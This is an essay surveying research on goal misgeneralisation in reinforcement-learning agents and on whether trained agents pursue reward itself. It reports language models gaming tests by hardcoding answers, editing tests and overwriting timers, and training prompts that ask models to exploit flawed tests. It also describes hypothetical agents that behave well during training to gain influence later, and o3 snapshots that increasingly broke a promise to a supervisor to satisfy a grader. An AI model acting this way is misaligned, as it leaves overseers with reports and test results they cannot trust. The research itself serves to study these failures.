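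In a variant of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this counts as misgeneralisation depends on whether the developers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and their reward for reaching yellow lines was consistent with both.

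In the last game, the agent uses up a key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent treated collecting keys as a goal in itself, even though its developers rewarded only opening chests.

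### How a correct reward leaves the goal open

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give an exact account of how this can happen. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but part of its argument applies to any goal.

Let *U* be the objective that the developers use in training, *Ũ* some other objective, and *S* the set of conditions available in training. Friedl and colleagues call the training environment *ambiguous* between the two objectives if they have the same optimal policies under every training condition σ. Writing Π\* for the set of optimal policies, this means

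$$\Pi^*_{U}(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde U}(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S$$

They call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. *Ũ* also *substantially diverges* from *U* if, under some possible condition, every policy optimal for *Ũ* does very badly by *U*.

The corridor meets both conditions if *U* rewards touching the coin and *Ũ* rewards reaching cell 7. The same policy is best for both objectives while the coin is in cell 7, but when the coin is in cell 1, the best policy for *Ũ* earns no reward under *U*.

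Friedl and colleagues consider training methods that might produce any agent that is optimal by *U* under the training conditions. They prove that such a method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises if the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that is optimal by *Ũ* under all conditions is also optimal by *U* throughout training, so the method might produce it. Outside training, where the objectives diverge, this agent competently does what *Ũ* rewards but does very badly by *U*.

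This proves that misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it is likely. Real training methods don't treat all optimal agents alike. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from repeated training runs that differed only in their random starting points, so something in the networks or the training algorithm must favour "right" over "coin". They expect training to favour goals that depend on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback. Keys, for example, offer more frequent feedback than chests. Other kinds of training may favour the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after further training in the test levels without any information about reward.

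Two goals can also be hard to tell apart when they match only approximately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares a reward for chests alone with a reward for both chests and keys. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys still ends up opening chests, so the two rewards are hard to distinguish. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent reveals the difference by making long detours for keys.

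In one game, Shah and colleagues trained an agent with a reward for collecting apples and a penalty for being caught by a monster. The agent could also pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, though it had never received a reward for a shield. Its training contained the information needed to distinguish the goal of collecting apples from the goal of collecting shields, but an agent that always preferred shields did well enough in training. The problem disappeared when Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 100 steps.

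More varied training can therefore remove one ambiguity, though others may remain. If the corridor's developers also train the agent with the coin in cell 1, the goal "reach cell 7" no longer does well. But "reach the end wall nearer the coin" fits both arrangements. It fails if the coin is in cell 3 and the agent is in cell 2, because the agent walks left to the wall, away from the coin.

### What 108 agents preferred

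In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents come to pursue after different kinds of training. Their agents move around 8-by-8 mazes in which each square has a 0.2 probability of being a wall. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of 1, and each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of −0.1. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps.

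The goal object is a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, which gives twelve possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second object, either red or black. They left out blue because the agents' networks handle red and blue in equivalent ways. This made 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

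Every test maze contained two objects, although the agents had only ever seen one at a time. Brown and Young also added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent made 100 attempts with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such objects. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score *V* for each agent, using the Elo system that chess players use for ratings. The scores predict how often the agent picks object A over object B:

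$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A single set of scores can fit an agent's choices only if those choices are consistent with one another. For example, if the agent picks A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, it must pick A over C with odds of 6 to 1. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure excludes near-ties and comes from a larger group of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

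For the 108 agents, shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that preferred other red objects to other diamonds. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred both blue things and diamonds, although its latest reward depended on neither feature. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and new preferences developed less. For example, after training on red crosses, an agent that had already pursued red objects of another shape valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses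 alone. In such cases, reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also wanted to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training. Each of their agents has 4.8 million parameters, but their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training with only ten adjustable numbers:

1. Describe each object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise.
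2. Start with ten equal numbers, *w*. The value of an object is *v* = φ · *Sw*, where the matrix *S* controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much the value of one feature affects another.
3. Turn values into choices. With one object in the maze, the probability of reaching it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two, the probability of reaching each is proportional to its eᵛ, and the probability of reaching neither is proportional to 1.
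4. Simulate a stage of training by changing *w* in 100 small steps, each of which makes the agent more likely to reach the goal object. An extra term of strength τ keeps this probability from rising all the way to 1.
5. If there is a second stage, repeat the last step with the new goal object, starting from the *w* that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust *S*, τ and the starting value of *w* to reduce the error. All the agents share the same 57 settings.

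When a stage runs to completion without an irrelevant object in the maze, the value of the goal object settles at 1/τ. A simplified case reproduces several of the experimental results. In this case, all features gain value at the same rate, starting from 0, and training stops when the goal object has a value of 2. After training on a blue diamond, "blue" and "diamond" each have a value of 1. Training on a red cross then adds 1 each to "red" and "cross" and leaves "blue" and "diamond" unchanged, so the old preferences persist.

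If the second object is a blue cross instead, it starts with a value of 1 because it is blue. It needs 1 more, which "blue" and "cross" share equally. "Blue" rises to 1.5, but "cross" reaches only 0.5, half of what it would have reached if the agent had trained on the blue cross alone. The order also matters, because reversing the two stages would leave "cross" with 1 and "diamond" with 0.5.

The settings that Brown and Young fitted to their agents also explain the difference between crosses and diamonds. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value, but gives a red ring only about 25%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond about 42% of the red diamond's value and a red ring about 47%.

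Brown and Young measured how far the predicted choices were from the real ones, where zero is perfect. The model's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing and 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage of training. Even when its settings were fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than either alternative did. A version that left out the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, so order explains only a little of the variation. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once, so the strong influence of shape may be peculiar to their networks.

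### The argument from misgeneralisation

These experiments support an argument that a trained agent can have a goal of its own making, different from the one its developers rewarded:

1. The agent acts competently out of distribution.
2. Its choices there are coherent, and they adjust to obstacles.
3. The specified reward does not explain those choices.
4. So the agent is pursuing a goal, and it isn't the goal that the developers rewarded.

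The conclusion follows only if pursuing a goal is the best explanation of competent, coherent and flexible behaviour. A sceptic can reply that the agent just has a habit, such as going right. An agent with a habit gives the same kind of response to the same kind of input, whatever the result.

The agent in CoinRun jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies on levels it has never seen. But a fairly simple habit, such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way", would produce the same behaviour.

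Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes the habit more plausible. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going, which rules out the wall as its destination. Its behaviour gives no sign of a place where it would stop, though one could still say that its goal is to get as far right as possible.

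Two parts of the agent's network suggest different goals. The *actor* chooses the actions, and the *critic* estimates the value of each situation during training. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. This suggests that the goal is to reach the wall, whereas the actor's choices suggest that it is to move right.

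The mouse's behaviour in mazes is harder for the sceptic to explain. Each maze has only one route between any two places, so the way to the upper right corner often leads left or down. A mouse that could only go up and right would get stuck in the first dead end, but this one reached the corner in mazes it had never seen.

Brown and Young's agents were less competent, often reaching neither object. A typical object had a lower score than "neither", which means an agent was more likely to run out of time than to reach it. The results are good evidence of which objects the agents prefer, but weaker evidence that the agents pursue them competently.

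**Coherence and adjustment.** High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't rule out a simple attraction to certain shapes and colours, since a set of scores could also predict the choices of a moth that flies towards the brighter of two lamps. Brown and Young's mazes are fairly open, so an agent that just steps towards the most attractive object will often reach it. Coherent choices are stronger evidence of a goal when the agent has to take a roundabout route to act on them.

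In one experiment, the behaviour of Gopher, a large language model, seems better explained by a habit than by a goal. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples of a dialogue in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate "6 + 2", it asked, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, and its behaviour meets their definition of goal misgeneralisation. But the model may only have been continuing the pattern in the examples, which always had a question before the answer. The definition doesn't require an internal goal, so meeting it doesn't settle whether Gopher has one.

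Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to decide between the two explanations. For a path τ through a maze, they calculate how probable it would be for an agent pursuing some reward *R*, and how probable it would be for a *device*, *d*, which follows a fixed rule. They average over many possible rewards and many possible devices, weighting each by its prior probability η:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

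If the first number is larger, pursuit of a goal explains the path better. This calculation was tested on computer-generated paths that imitated different kinds of behaviour. When a path led efficiently to the goal's former location, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. For paths that imitated a loss of capability, the probability was only about 0.07.

The comparison depends heavily on which devices it includes. In this experiment, a device could respond only to the kind of square directly ahead, in the direction of its last move. This includes "always go right" but excludes a table that lists the best move for every position. The test can therefore rule out very simple habits, but not the lookup table that might control the agent in the corridor.

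**The role of reward.** When the mouse goes to an empty corner, it isn't doing what would earn the specified reward, so the reward doesn't explain its behaviour in that sense. A mouse that was good at pursuing cheese would go to the cheese. But the reward does help to explain how the mouse came to behave this way, because training reinforced going to the corner. For example, Brown and Young's model predicts an agent's preferences fairly well by simulating how past rewards shaped them, even though they include preferences for colours and shapes that had nothing to do with the agent's latest reward. The third premise is therefore true of the goal that organises the behaviour now, but false of the behaviour's causes.

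The mouse might instead be seeking the reward and mistakenly believe that it is in the corner. In that case, its goal would still be the rewarded one. This explanation is less plausible for the agent that followed the wrong bot, since it kept following the bot despite repeated negative rewards. But that agent might also have been pursuing reward and been bad at learning from its mistakes, so we need separate evidence on whether trained agents aim at reward.

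### An experiment to separate habit from goal

A good test would put the agent in situations where the habit and the goal lead to different actions. The straight corridor has no such situations, even with a patch of ice that keeps sliding the agent back.

Suppose instead that the developers bend the corridor, so the agent has to go left for several steps before a passage leads round to the right-hand end. An agent with only the habit will walk into the nearest wall and stay there, while one trying to reach that end will take the detour. But an agent that has never had to step left may fail because it lacks the skill, so failure alone wouldn't show that it had no goal. The developers therefore need to train it on many layouts, including some with detours, while always keeping the coin at the far end. They can then test it on new kinds of detour with the coin somewhere else.

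They should also change the route while the agent is on its way, by closing one passage and opening another. If the agent turns round and takes the new passage, a memorised route can't explain its behaviour. They could also move the supposed destination past the point where the agent would normally stop, or behind the agent's starting point, and see whether the agent follows it. For Brown and Young's agents, a similar test would put a less preferred object straight ahead and a more preferred one behind a wall, so that the agent has to move away from the preferred object at first to reach it. If the agent still goes for the preferred object, simple attraction is a poor explanation.

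The mouse has already passed part of this test, because its mazes require detours. A sceptic who attributes the detours to a more complicated habit, such as "at each junction, take the branch that leads to the upper right corner", has to describe that habit by its outcome, because the rule fits the mouse's different turns only in that they all lead to the same place. Behaviour that has to be described this way is organised to bring the outcome about, which is what having a pursued goal means here. There may still be no fact about whether the goal is the corner or something that usually goes with it, and reaching it may still count as a malfunction by the standard of the mouse's training. The agent in CoinRun has not passed a comparable test, and "go right, and jump when something is in the way" remains a reasonable description of what it learned.

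## Whether trained agents aim at reward itself

The mouse that ran to an empty corner might have wanted reward and been wrong about where to find it. This reading fits the textbook description of an agent as maximising reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that this description is misleading. He says that reward changes an agent during training, but that the agent needn't end up wanting reward or even representing it.

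### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument is about *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network's weights so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, an action *a* that the agent takes in state *s* at time *t* changes the weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable in that state. The return *G* and the step size η determine how far to move them.

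Suppose a single weight θ controls what the corridor agent does in cell 4, so that it steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 this is 50%. The agent happens to step right, walks on to the coin and gets a return of 0.81. With η = 1, the weight rises by 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.4, and the probability of stepping right rises to 60%. The algorithm then discards the 0.81. The policy never received it as an input and doesn't store it.

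Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something nice that the agent must want. His example is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The person thinks about the friends, the way to the shop and when to take a bite. The taste of the pizza releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, few of which were about reward. If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the reward would have strengthened that thought, and the person might gradually have come to care about reward itself. Turner therefore accepts that training can produce an agent that wants reward, but he doesn't think it has to.

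He makes the same point about a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's ability to spot rubbish, pick it up and put it away. Suppose it later works out that the button changes its network. Pressing the button would make it more inclined to press buttons, but nothing has yet trained it to care about that. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since a robot focused on pressing buttons would neglect the rubbish.

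Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A diner who fits this definition would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. Turner admits in a footnote that most people, unless they were really hungry, would probably take the pleasure without the pizza, but he doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, though he claims it won't be their main motive.

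### Doesn't training select for wanting reward?

Training keeps whatever earns reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues reward. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people don't generally aim to do that.

Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it, so a trained agent's goal could be reward or any of those other things. This is the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe, with reward added as a candidate goal.

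Some algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner thinks these proofs have little bearing on real agents, because they assume that the agent explores everything. A robot that tried every possible action, for example, would soon destroy itself.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Turner's essay that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. He therefore expects training to favour pursuing reward. The two strategies get the same reward only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition. The condition failed for the cleaning robot, which got more reward by hiding the mess than by cleaning. A robot that wanted a clean room would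 have received less reward than one that wanted reward, but one that wanted the room to *look* clean would have received just as much.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, replied that the order of learning matters, because an agent may come to want the task done before it discovers that it could earn more reward another way. If it can foresee that trying the other way would change what it wants, it may avoid trying, and training would then never strengthen the alternative. Lukas Finnveden found this less convincing when the reward never quite matches the task, since an agent that thinks about reward could then earn slightly more on almost every attempt.

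Neither side can settle by argument alone whether trained agents aim at reward. The evolution example shows that one can't infer a desire for reward from selection for reward, but Turner grants that trained agents could still have that desire.

Turner also claims that a reward function doesn't express how good outcomes are and so isn't an objective at all. Chris van Merwijk accepted the account of how reward changes a network but thought that nothing further followed from refusing to call the reward function an objective. He seems to be right, because developers can use a reward function both to rank outcomes and to update a network, much as a teacher can use marks both to judge essays and to encourage pupils. Turner needs only the weaker claim that training on the reward function doesn't automatically give the network the same ranking.

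### Agents that predict reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't learn a separate model of what its actions lead to. A *model-based* agent has such a model and can plan with it. If it also learns to predict reward, and it chooses among imagined courses of action by taking the one with the highest predicted total, it seems natural to say that the agent aims at reward, because it computes predicted reward and acts on it.

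But predicted reward can differ from real reward. If the coin was always in cell 7 during training, a planner in the corridor might have learned to predict a reward of 1 for reaching that cell. When the coin is in cell 1, the planner still plans a route to cell 7, where it receives no reward. We could say that it pursues reward and has a false belief about where to find it, or that it pursues cell 7 and its "reward" prediction is one in name only. If the planner is still learning, the missing reward should correct the prediction and lead it to go elsewhere, which would support the first description. If its network is frozen, it may keep going to cell 7 indefinitely.

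The same model-free *training algorithm* can produce different kinds of *policy*. Suppose a machine has two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and the rewards swap from time to time. A network that receives no input may learn to pull the left lever, and if its weights are then frozen, it will keep pulling that lever after a swap. If the network instead receives its recent rewards as input and is trained through many swaps, it can learn to try the other lever after a run of zeros, and it can still do so once its weights are frozen.

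This network uses reward as information while it acts, which Turner's account leaves out. Calling reward its goal may go too far, though, because "change levers after five zeros" describes its behavior equally well. Giving an agent reward as an input is also not enough to make it pursue reward. The agent that Shah and colleagues misled with a bot had access to its past rewards but kept following the bot.

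### Do language models that cheat prove Turner wrong?

Large language models trained on programming tasks often cheat, for example by writing the test answers into the program instead of solving the problem. Many people took this *reward hacking* as proof that the models aimed at reward and that Turner had been wrong.

Turner replied in 2025 that the term covers two kinds of behaviour: *gaming the specification*, which is finding an unintended way to produce output that scores well, and *optimising reward*, which is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He classes almost all the observed cheating as gaming the specification. A model that copies in the answers makes the tests pass, and it might be aiming only at that and not at the reward that follows. He also cited an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to lead a model, step by step, to alter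 its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

What a model writes while reasoning doesn't settle whether it aims at reward itself. "To get a higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how AI systems talk in stories. The model might also be aiming at reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

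Turner has withdrawn his argument that agents would acquire other goals long before they had any idea of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so they can have thoughts about reward from the start, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. To count against this prediction, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, without instructions or demonstrations to do so. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself.

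One objection is that reward tampering is hard to distinguish from specification gaming. In one reported case, developers asked an AI system to make a function run faster, and it overwrote the timer so that the measured time was zero. The same action counts as reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but as specification gaming if the timer only supplies an input to it.

Some models may also have a goal somewhere between reward and what the developers intended, such as to "solve the task" in a sense that includes doctoring the tests. That goal is closer to reward, though a model that has it might not aim at the reward number itself. Turner's reply fairly defends what he wrote, but his criteria are so demanding that a model could fail to meet them and still have a goal much like reward.

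### Different motives with the same score

The *behavioural selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, describes why training scores reveal so little about motives. It starts with *cognitive patterns*, which are tendencies inside an agent that affect what it does, such as a desire or a rule of thumb. Each pattern's actions have consequences, and some of these affect whether training strengthens the pattern. Drawn as a causal graph, a simplified version of the story runs:

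actions → tests pass → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the deployed agent → long-term results

A pattern is more likely to survive if its actions cause it to be strengthened. An agent can achieve this by aiming at any of several points on the graph:

| What the agent aims at | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|
| A mixture of things that lead to reward, such as passing tests and pleasing users | These things usually bring reward in training |
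| Reward itself, or having influence once deployed | It does whatever scores well |
| Something it could do with that influence, such as gaining power | It has to score well to get the influence |

If they are capable enough, all three agents will cheat on a test when cheating earns more reward and work honestly when it doesn't. Selection can't favour one over another while they behave identically, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as which motive is simplest for a network to learn. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that an agent with a long-term plan must also work out that scoring well serves the plan. That extra reasoning may disappear if it makes no difference during training.

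The model leaves out what happens when agents reflect on their own motives, which Mallen thinks could matter more than selection. Still, it gives a good reason to be careful about inferring a desire for reward from a high score.

Redwood Research also argues that people who worry about reward-seekers define the category too narrowly. A desire for reward is plausible because it's a single, simple goal that works in every training task, but other goals share this advantage. Redwood Research calls AIs with any of these goals *fitness-seekers*. One fitness-seeker might want a high reward for the whole attempt, while another might care only about the return credited to its current action. These goals are equivalent when there is a single reward at the end, as there usually is for language models, but they can differ if the developers evaluate each action separately.

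A third kind of fitness-seeker wants its own tendencies to influence the deployed system, and would give up reward for that. To tell it apart from a reward-seeker, developers could run what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*. They give the agent genuine control over its own training in a sealed-off environment and let it set its reward as high as it likes, though it knows that doing so may cost it deployment. An idealised reward-seeker takes the reward. An influence-seeker behaves itself and waits. (In practice the reward-seeker might not believe the offer.)

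Even an agent that does whatever training rewards could have any of several goals. An agent that aims for the number used to update its weights would overwrite that number if it could, even if the tests failed.

### When variety favours thinking about reward

A toy model from 2026 suggests when training would favour reward-seeking over a collection of separate skills. Suppose an agent thinks about reward in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task. It succeeds with probability *a* when it does and *b* when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

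$$J = pa + (1-p)b$$

In a simple version, training changes the log-odds of each of these probabilities in proportion to the effect on *J*. The log-odds of *p* then grow at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), and the log-odds of *b* grow at the rate (1 − *p*)*b*(1 − *b*).

If the agent starts with *p* = 0.01, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, its tendency to think about reward grows at a rate of about 0.002, while its ordinary skill at the task improves at about 0.24, roughly 120 times as fast. Reward-seeking may therefore lose its advantage before it could become common.

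Suppose instead that there are many tasks, and that skill at one doesn't help with the others, but learning to think about reward in one makes the agent equally likely to do so in all of them. Every task then reinforces the tendency to think about reward, so with 120 tasks this tendency starts out growing as fast as the skill at each one. The rarer such thinking is at first, the more varied the training has to be before it becomes dominant.

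This depends on the assumptions that thinking about reward helps early on and carries over well between tasks, and nobody has established that real training meets them. But the toy model does show how reward could be one of the few things that thousands of unrelated training tasks have in common. Turner's example of a person who learns about pizza by eating it leaves this out, because it involves only one kind of activity.

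### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If several motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour, developers might be able to influence which one a model acquires without changing the reward. In *inoculation prompting*, developers try to do this by adding an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then removing it afterwards.

One version of the instruction, from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), tells the model that some training tasks have flaws and gives an example of a program that exits before a test can catch it. It explicitly asks the model to exploit such flaws whenever it can, and describes this as helpful, aligned behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the idea as moving the trigger for bad behaviour out of the prompts the model will ordinarily see. The model learns to cheat when it has permission, ideally without learning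 to cheat in general.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to write a program containing an arithmetic expression, but they could also pass by tampering with the test. During training, the prompt included an instruction pointing to this loophole, and both models tampered with the test nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the instruction for evaluation, the cheating almost disappeared.

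The experiment shows that a model can earn reward by cheating on almost every attempt and still not cheat by default. It doesn't rule out that these models had a general desire for reward. A model that wanted reward might still not use the loophole without the instruction if it took the missing instruction as a sign that cheating would no longer be rewarded, or if it didn't think of the loophole without a reminder.

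The tendency to misbehave can remain in the model, however. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied models trained to write insecure code, a kind of training that can also make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, it rarely behaved badly afterwards under an ordinary prompt. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and prompts about writing code, including "You write secure code", brought it back to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common remedies can hide bad behaviour, which then appears only when something in the context triggers it.

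All this fits Turner's view that reward shapes an agent's tendencies and doesn't become its goal. What the agent learns depends on both the instruction and the reward, so developers can't infer what it will learn from the reward function alone.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent that aims at reward should change its behaviour when its beliefs about what brings reward change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests this experimentally. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the preferences of its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its output. A model that writes good code for its own sake is therefore not reward-seeking, however much reward it earns.

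The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and textbooks, to change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. Telling the models this directly might have made them suspect a test. The documents did not describe how AI systems respond to such a grader, because the models might then have copied that behaviour.

An early version of the experiment failed. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The final version therefore sets two authorities against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents have the grader favouring style *f* and the users favouring the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

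$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader favours } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users favour } f)$$

where logit *R* is the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that the model would have little other reason to prefer one.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect its training hadn't fully worked.

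They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew between the earliest and latest snapshots. Contests that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later snapshots probably hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

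In a more serious test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader who wants the task done and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
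| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 on the log-odds scale. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

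**How far this counts against Turner.** The right-hand column of the table comes close to his original test. In that column, the leadership wants the task done but the grader rewards honesty, and the late snapshot usually gives up the task. But the snapshot might also value honesty for its own sake, since even the early snapshot broke its promise only 24% of the time. Both columns are needed to show how much the behavior depends on the grader. The model also didn't try to alter the reward signal, so the result wouldn't meet Turner's 2025 criteria.

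Other evidence suggests that some models represent their graders. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned increasingly about how its tasks were graded or rewarded over part of its training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade*, a later discussion by the researchers, notes that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same period. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and reduced its reward in training. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reward only acts on a model from outside.

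The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the grader increasingly guided o3's behaviour in these tasks, but the o3 results come from one training run. Training on documents also creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* found that such documents fail to inoculate a model against the wider bad effects of reward hacking, so they may not change everything that a real change of belief would. The experiment leaves the model's ultimate goal open, because the definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it in order to avoid modification.

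### A goal about reward is not the reward function

Suppose the late snapshot does aim at whatever its grader rewards. Its goal then matches the specified reward in content, but the two are still different things, because the reward function is in the developers' code and the goal is a state of the trained model. Editing the code would not by itself change the goal.

Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader, without having to change any real grader, and the model's behaviour followed the belief. If the real grader's score doesn't depend on the style of quotation marks, a model that uses single ones to score higher gains nothing by the standard of its own goal. It has made a mistake about reward, which is possible only because its goal, its beliefs and the actual reward are distinct.

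An agent's goal and the reward also differ in deployment, where a frozen agent may receive no reward. Redwood Research considers it plausible that an agent that wants reward would keep acting as if it were in training. If so, its goal would still guide its behaviour after the reward had stopped.

None of this makes reward the agent's own standard in the stronger sense. The philosopher Patrick Butlin holds that some agents have reward as their goal, but he bases this on how they learned. An agent might also pursue reward only because it acquired that goal in training.

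### Reward as the prize and reward as evidence

"The agent cares about reward" can also mean two things. On a *constitutive* reading, the agent values reward itself, so more reward is more success. On an *evidential* reading, the agent values something else and treats the reward signal as information about it, as a cook uses a thermometer to check whether meat is done. Similarly, Davidson's man with the carbon copies cares about the bottom sheet itself, not the signs of how it is turning out.

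Suppose a robot has tidied a room and is unsure how good that is. Its initial estimate is 0, with a variance of 1, and it then receives a reward of 10. If it treats the reward as perfectly accurate, it raises its estimate to 10. If it assumes the reward has random error, also with a variance of 1, the usual statistical rule for normally distributed quantities gives the initial estimate and the reward equal weight, so the new estimate is 5. If it knows that it produced the reward by tampering with the sensor, the reward is not evidence about the room, and the estimate stays at 0.

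A robot that values reward and one that treats reward as evidence that the task is done may behave identically when the signal is perfectly accurate. They behave differently when given Turner's choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. The robot that values reward takes the 10 and leaves the room as it is, while the other tidies up, because it has no use for a reward that falsely indicates the room is tidy.

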